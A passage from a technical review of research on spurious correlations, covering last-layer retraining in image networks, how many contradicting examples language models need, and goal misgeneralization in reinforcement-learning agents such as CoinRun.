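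Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network. If η_core² and η_spu² are the noise variances of the two features, the best predictor on the training data gives the core feature the share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight and gives the spurious feature the rest. When α is small, a new final layer has to amplify the core signal to recover the label. It then amplifies the noise from the spurious feature as well. Ye and colleagues prove that, after long training, the error of the retrained network is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error, provided the core feature is the less noisy one.

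They place Waterbirds in the favourable region, with no core noise and 5% spurious noise, which is the minority share. Deleting the minority images removes the spurious noise. With a core variance of 0.01, α falls from 0.83 to 0.5 to 0.09 as the spurious variance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.001, and reaches zero when the spurious feature has no noise. Waterbirds probably has a little core noise, though, because some of its labels are wrong, as Hill and colleagues note.

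The theory would therefore predict damage at λ = 1, yet decoded accuracy was 89.9%, compared with a starting value of 88.7%. This does not refute the theory, which assumes a linear network, unlimited data and very long training, whereas fine-tuning makes a limited number of small changes to a large network. But it suggests that whether the bird feature survives depends partly on how gently the network was trained. Izmailov and colleagues found that at the standard correlation strength, decoded accuracy was close to its peak within five passes through the data and did not decline with longer training. The same measurement at λ = 1 would be more informative.

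### Hair colour without blond men

Learning is easier to detect on CelebA, where the floor is 73.1%. Networks trained without any blond men reached a decoded accuracy of 89.0%, about 16 points above the floor, so they must have learned something about hair colour from their training photographs.

However, the correlation in this experiment is not perfect. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the groups.

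| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Of the men, 98% are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond. If we count blond women and non-blond men as the examples where the two features agree, λ is just 0.55. Deleting the blond men raises λ to 0.56 and the correlation coefficient from 0.31 to 0.34. In Waterbirds, the same kind of deletion raises the coefficient from 0.87 to 1.

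A network trained without blond men still has to distinguish 22,880 blond women from 71,629 other women, and sex doesn't help with that. The experiment shows that hair colour learned from women can be decoded in men. This is a useful result about missing groups, but it does not show that a network learns a core feature it does not need.

The CelebA runs also confirm that decoding needs images the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused blond men from the original training set to retrain the last layer, decoded accuracy was only 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used validation images. They explain that a network's activations for images it has trained on differ from those for new images, so the new layer fits a pattern that does not hold at test time. Anyone who compared 80.7% with the 89.0% reached when the original training set had no blond men might conclude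 that removing the minority group improves the representation.

CelebA networks that started from random weights reached 85.0%, so pretraining is not essential there. CelebA's training set is 34 times as large as that of Waterbirds, and hair colour is probably easier to learn than bird type. Training every layer from scratch on a small balanced set gave 77.8% on the worst group, compared with 35.6% for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues do not report how accurately hair colour can be decoded from an untrained network, where a feature as simple as colour might already be fairly easy to decode. They also did not train a network from random weights without the blond men.

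On CelebA too, stronger pretraining is leaving less room for further training to improve accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues decoded hair colour with 88.3% accuracy from a ConvNext XLarge network that had not been trained on CelebA faces, while their best network after training reached 92.2%.

### Tests since 2025

Recent studies of natural images each fill part of the gap. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) tests Waterbirds at λ = 1, in both the standard and the reversed task. It gives the network a few pairs of images that show the same bird on both backgrounds, and it measures only the network's use of the core feature. Hill and colleagues did decode the core feature, but only up to λ ≈ 0.952, and their image networks were pretrained. Holstege and colleagues added a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, but kept the standard training groups.

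None of the three studies measures how decoded accuracy changes as the last few minority images are removed. One could test this for birds by pretraining a network on images without birds, then fine-tuning it with 240, 50, 10 or 0 minority images. Matching runs at λ = 0.5 would show how much the network can learn about birds from a fine-tuning set of that size.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

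Medical images are a harder test because they look less like ImageNet photographs. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches appeared on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. They created the missing group by pasting patches into 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing.

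| Group | Accuracy, ordinary training (use) | Accuracy after last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch (none in training) | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. The lowest accuracy of any group after retraining is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch.

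Before retraining, a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions. The network's weakness there may have more to do with class imbalance, as only 12% of the training images were malignant. After retraining, a patch made both classes much easier to classify, which would be unexpected whether the new layer ignored patches or treated them as a sign of a benign lesion. A possible explanation is that the benign patches were real and the malignant ones were pasted in. Detecting the pasting would improve accuracy in both groups, so retraining would favor a layer that did so. In that case, the 98.6% figure would be weak evidence of how well the network represents the lesion.

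Le and colleagues have more direct evidence that retraining leaves some reliance on patches. They mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons in the last hidden layer. Retraining set 96% of the final-layer weights to zero, including those on neurons that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Le and colleagues show this only in example images, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate. Their evidence agrees with Chew and Wang's later finding that single channels in a Dominoes network mix core and spurious signals.

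Sometimes a balanced set cannot be made. Izmailov and colleagues studied chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the spurious feature is a chest drain used to treat it. As far as they know, the data contain no healthy patients with a drain, so they refitted the last layer on all the validation images, where a drain still indicated disease.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Refitting the final layer raised the AUC from 68.8% to 71.6% for whichever group of sick patients had the lower AUC, those with a drain or those without. They suggest that the original final layer already weighted the features well. The refitted layer may also have kept using the drain, so the 71.6% does not reliably measure how well the network represents the disease.

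## Language models and reinforcement-learning agents given a few contradicting examples

Language models, like image networks pretrained on photographs, can often extract the core feature before any training on correlated data. Most experiments on them measure how many contradicting examples a model needs before it uses that feature. Game-playing agents usually start from random weights, so they have to learn to recognise the core feature, such as a coin, as well as learn that it matters. In both fields, researchers have mostly measured behaviour.

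### Ten sentences in ten thousand

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied both the amount of pretraining and the number of contradicting examples. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words of English. They also used the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes.

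The core feature was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the spurious feature was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. Each training set had 10,000 sentences, and the two features disagreed in 0, 10, 30 or 100 of them, so λ was 1, 0.999, 0.997 or 0.99.

The test sentences came from new templates, and the two features predicted opposite labels in every sentence. Warstadt and colleagues measured which feature each model used by computing the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the correct labels. A model scores 1 if it follows the grammatical feature, −1 if it follows the surface feature, and 0 if it guesses.

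| Words of pretraining text | Minority share at which grammar begins to win | Minority sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | transition not complete at 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | partway through the transition at 0% | none |

These numbers are far smaller than those for networks trained from scratch. In one task, the core feature was whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, and the spurious feature was whether it was in title case, with a capital letter at the start of most words. The public RoBERTa learned to follow the verb after processing ten contradicting sentences five times each. The coloured-digit network at λ = 0.995 processed minority images 1,350 times and still misclassified every image in its worst group.

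Even when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly, with no contradicting sentences, the public model usually followed the grammar. Nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured grammar over "the", so the preference must have come from pretraining, and the models pretrained on less text did not show it. The preference also depended on the cue, since without contradicting examples most of the models ignored sentence length but relied heavily on capitalisation.

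Warstadt and colleagues call the switch from surface features to grammatical ones a phase transition. The switch is steep, happening within a roughly threefold change in the minority share. But they tested only three nonzero shares and pooled the results of 20 tasks, so each task might switch abruptly at its own share, or all of them might shift smoothly over the same range. Too little training is a less likely explanation here than in the image experiments, because longer fine-tuning did not help in their pilot runs.

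To check whether the models could represent the features, they also fine-tuned each pretrained model on one feature at a time, with no competing cue. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on new templates, except on two grammatical features in models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. When a model scored below 0.7 on a feature, which corresponds to about 85% correct, they left its results on that feature out of the main comparison.

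The models with little pretraining could mostly be fine-tuned to use the grammatical features, but they still relied on surface features when trained on sentences where the two were correlated. Success on this fine-tuning test is weaker evidence that a model already had the features than decoding them from its representations with the weights fixed, because fine-tuning can change every weight and may build part of the feature. Warstadt and colleagues also ran the test on the pretrained models, before any training on correlated sentences, so it does not show whether that training later degraded the grammatical features.

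### Extractability

Why does one feature take ten contradicting examples and another take a thousand? Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether the answer lies in how easily a model can pick up each feature after pretraining, which they call extractability. It is close to what Hermann and colleagues later called availability, but Lovering and colleagues measured it in bits:

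1. Take sentences labelled by whether they have the feature, and divide them into blocks of increasing size, B₁ to B_k.
2. Charge one bit for each label in the first block, as if sending it to someone who cannot predict it.
3. Train a classifier on the blocks sent so far, and use its probabilities to encode the labels in the next block. A label that the classifier gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
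4. Repeat until the last block, and add up the cost.

The total is called the minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = |B₁| + Σᵢ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(y | x),

where i runs from 2 to k, the inner sum runs over the examples in block i, and pᵢ₋₁ is the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. A label predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.01 bits, so a feature that the classifier picks up early has a short code. The relative extractability of the core feature is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the core feature's MDL. Above 1, the core feature is the easier of the two.

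The MDL used by Lovering and colleagues measures how quickly the whole model can learn to detect a feature, starting from its pretrained weights. Researchers often call this kind of measurement probing, but Lovering and colleagues did not freeze the network, so a feature could have a short code even if a linear readout of the frozen activations would miss it.

They first trained a small recurrent network from random weights on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. Each training set had 200,000 sequences, with a minority share of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

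| Core feature | MDL of the core feature (thousands of bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 242 | 0.001 |
| First number equals the last | 398 | 0.001 |

When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors on minority examples with only 200 of them in the training set (0.1%). When it was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training set contradicted the spurious feature. A 10% share meant 20,000 minority sequences, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. Hermann and Lampinen had found a similar failure with parity, but with only 256 training examples.

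The two largest MDL values should not be taken literally, because both exceed the 200 thousand bits needed to send the 200,000 labels at one bit each. Lovering and colleagues explain that their classifiers overfitted the small early blocks, and a confident wrong prediction takes many bits to correct. The values rank the features sensibly, but they do not show that one is 1.6 times as hard as another.

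The main experiments used pretrained models and 2,000 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one task, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The number of contradicting sentences ranged from 0 to 1,000 across the same seven minority shares. For each of 20 pairs of core and spurious features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model's F-score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99.

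They computed the rank correlation between this share and relative extractability. A value of −1 would mean that the ordering by extractability was exactly the reverse of the ordering by evidence needed.

| Model | Rank correlation with the share needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the core feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer contradicting examples the models needed. When the core feature was the easier one, T5 used it even with no minority sentences. BERT and T5 learned all 20 core features to above 99% accuracy from comparable sentences with no competing cue, so their errors at low minority shares reflect which feature they used rather than an inability to learn the core one. The recurrent network could learn only 11 of the 20, which makes its correlation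 harder to interpret.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across 20 pairs does not prove that extractability causes the difference. They suggest changing a feature's extractability by first training the model on a related task, then repeating the experiment. The results also can't show whether the change in use is abrupt, because the share needed is defined as the share at which the F-score reaches 0.99, whether the score rises slowly or suddenly.

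Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that is not extractable enough beforehand. That is plausible, but they measured extractability only before fine-tuning, so a core feature that stays unused could afterward be as easy to extract as before, or harder to extract.

### When only one kind of contradiction appears

In the bird example, the minority images are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Lovering and colleagues used only one kind of minority example, which had the spurious feature without the core feature. They chose this design because it resembles real language data, and because sentences with the core feature but not the spurious one are often hard to write.

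As a result, three rules are possible instead of two.

| Features in the example | Correct label | Follow the spurious feature | Follow the core feature | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no | no |
| Spurious only | no | yes | no | no |
| Core only (never in training) | yes | no | yes | no |

The minority examples eliminate the first rule but don't distinguish between the other two. Even at a minority share of 50%, a model can fit the training set perfectly while still requiring the spurious feature. The test sets in the grammar experiments also left out the fourth row, so a model with a high F-score has started to use the core feature but may still be using the spurious one.

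The design also affects the scale, because a minority share of p unbalances the labels and makes the correlation coefficient (1 − p)/(1 + p) instead of 1 − 2p. The two are almost equal when p is small, but at p = 0.5 the coefficient is 0.33 rather than 0, so the spurious feature is still informative at λ = 0.5.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, kept this design but tested the missing row. They fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that receive a high numerical reward more likely. GPT-2 had to continue a film review. A second network rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the core feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review" in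 front of the rating.

When training included no prompts that contradicted the spurious correlation, models earned more reward on such prompts at test time if the core feature was easier to extract. With the easiest core feature, models needed no contradicting prompts in training to earn high reward on prompts containing only the spurious feature. With three harder core features, contradicting prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the same pattern.

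Results were mixed on prompts with only the core feature. In the rating task, training on more contradicting prompts also raised the reward on these core-only prompts, so that model seems to have learned the core rule. In most of the other tasks, it did not raise the reward on core-only prompts. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, or inferred the wrong feature. A model that requires both features would produce the same result.

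The 50% figure deserves particular caution. It comes from a task in which the core feature depended on the number of spaces, and reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when the minority share was high. Cruz and colleagues think this model may have learned to write negative text for every prompt. At a share of 50%, negative text would be correct for three quarters of the training prompts and for every prompt with only the spurious feature, so high reward on the spurious-only prompts would not show that GPT-2 had learned to count spaces.

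### Post-training with 10% and 90% spurious data

Chat models usually go through a stage called post-training, in which they learn by imitating good answers or from comparisons between better and worse ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious pattern. In one data set, for example, the pattern was an irrelevant date that appeared in good answers but not in bad ones.

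The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates the good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked as desirable or undesirable. Applying each method to nine data sets, three model sizes and two levels of contamination produced 162 trained models.

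| Task | Effect of going from 10% to 90% | Comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Large drop when the good answers were all "no answer"; uneven elsewhere | SFT often 40–48% accurate, DPO and KTO 30–34% |
| School mathematics | Little change, and sometimes a slight rise | DPO and KTO more accurate than SFT |
| Following instructions | Drop in most cases when good answers used only three words | Very low accuracy in the other two data sets at both levels |

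These results compare λ of roughly 0.55 with λ of roughly 0.95. The smaller networks lost their core features at higher values, so the results do not show that a nearly perfect spurious correlation is harmless. The percentages 10 and 90 are the shares of good answers that contain a date, not values of λ. If 90% of good answers contain a date and no bad answer does, date and quality agree in 95% of all answers. At 10%, they agree in 55%.

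The date is also part of the model's answer, not the question. A model can add a date to every answer and still get the arithmetic right, so following the cue need not reduce accuracy. In the data set where the good answers were all "no answer", the models learned the wrong behaviour directly from the training data, so accuracy fell without one feature displacing another. All of these figures measure behaviour, and Shuieh and colleagues did not test what the models represented.

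### A coin that moves in 2% of levels

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also follow a spurious cue. It usually remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

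The coin is the core feature, and the right-hand end of the level is the spurious one. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels, then measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran to the end. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced these failures, and higher shares reduced them further.

Agents also collect many coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with the coin in a fixed position, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, so it is poor evidence that the agent used the coin.

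Running right sometimes reaches a randomly placed coin by accident, so placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels gives a minority share of less than 2%. If running right misses the coin in roughly 40% to 45% of those levels, the minority share is just under 1%, or λ of about 0.99. With 100,000 training levels, the shortcut would fail in 800 to 900.

The experiment can't show whether the behaviour changed abruptly, because it compared 0% with 2% and tested nothing in between. The failures might disappear gradually over that range, or once the first few dozen coins are moved.

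The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of every level, and the agent learned to find coins wherever they were. Langosco and colleagues found much slower improvement in a maze where a mouse had to reach cheese. The cheese was always in the top right-hand corner at first, and they let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on the corner location until the region was quite large.

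In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. No training level had separated colour from shape, and the agent's preference for colour over shape matches the ranking that Hermann and Lampinen found in image networks.

### Smaller shares in mazes

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze games and trained agents from random weights on freshly generated levels. They varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the proxy (the spurious goal) call for different behaviour, using shares from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

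| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left-hand corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well by the proxy goal and badly by the true one. A small nonzero share is therefore not always enough, and the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. Part of the reason may be that an agent learns less from a contradicting level than a classifier does from a contradicting image. When a classifier gets a landbird wrong, the training label supplies the right answer. An agent that runs to an empty corner learns only that there was no reward, and it has to come across the cheese before it can learn what it should have done.

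Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that such a failure is possible under ordinary training. If the reward for each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a share α of levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α in average reward, because it loses at most 1 in each conflicting level and nothing in the others. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible average reward, it may therefore stop at this one when α is no larger than ε.

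This gives a cutoff that depends on how thoroughly the agent is trained. If ε is 0.01, the theorem allows failure at shares up to 1%, and better training would lower that limit. The theorem shows only that an agent with nearly optimal average reward could still be the proxy agent, not that training will find it. Longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish game, which is consistent with such a cutoff, but the effect was too small for the cutoff to be the whole explanation.

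The second method in the paper changes how much the rare levels count. An agent's regret on a level is the reward of the best possible agent minus its own:

regret = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level),

where V is the expected reward, π is the agent's current behaviour and π′ ranges over all possible behaviours. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, because a better mouse would have found the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents more often on levels with high regret. One version replays such levels, and another also makes slightly edited copies of them.

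All the regret-based versions reached the true goal in the corner game at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked in every game at every nonzero share, down to 0.001%. The rare levels therefore provided enough information to learn the true goal, and ordinary training failed because it gave them too little weight. This agrees with the image experiments in which rebalancing improved use of the core feature. However, the edited copies also add some variety, so weight is not the only difference between the methods.

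The strongest version computed the best possible reward exactly, which would rarely be possible in practice. When the method had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom got a high reward by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

In each game, performance on conflicting levels dropped when the share of such levels in training was below a threshold. The tested shares were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold is not just an effect of plotting the results against λ. But the curves average several runs, which may have failed at different shares, and they show only the agents' behaviour.

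### Looking for the coin in the activations

An agent that runs past a coin may still represent it internally. Langosco and colleagues partly tested this by examining their agents' critic, a second output that predicts future reward. They compared its predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no noticeable difference, while being near the end of the level raised the prediction a lot. This shows that the critic did not use the coin, but earlier layers may still have represented it.

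Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to measuring representation. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right, then trained a second network to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. One version of this network received the game image, and another received only the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer.

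| Input to the helper | Requests for help with a coin in view | Requests with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The helper that received the image asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, while the one that received the activations asked near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. If so, the perfect correlation in CoinRun left the core feature out of what the agent learned, as a perfect correlation did for vehicles in the Dominoes images.

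The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the helper was rewarded for collecting coins, not for detecting them. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked very well without any information about coins. Both helpers did better than the expert playing alone. The second helper's behaviour shows which cues it used, and it may have ignored a weak coin signal because, as with the agent, an easier cue was good enough.

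A more direct test would be to train a linear readout on the agent's activations to report whether a coin is in view, and where. An untrained agent would provide a floor for the readout's accuracy, and an agent trained with the coin always placed at random would provide a ceiling. Comparing agents trained with the coin moved in 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 2% of levels would show whether the activations begin to encode the coin at a lower percentage than the one at which the agent starts to pursue it, or only at the same percentage.

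Testing whether fine-tuning degrades a language model's core features requires the same readout before and after. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues measured extractability only before fine-tuning, so their results show whether the models came to use a pretrained feature. For the pairs in which a model followed the spurious feature, a frozen readout on balanced sentences could show whether the core feature was still as decodable as in the pretrained model, and whether ten or a hundred contradicting sentences affected this.
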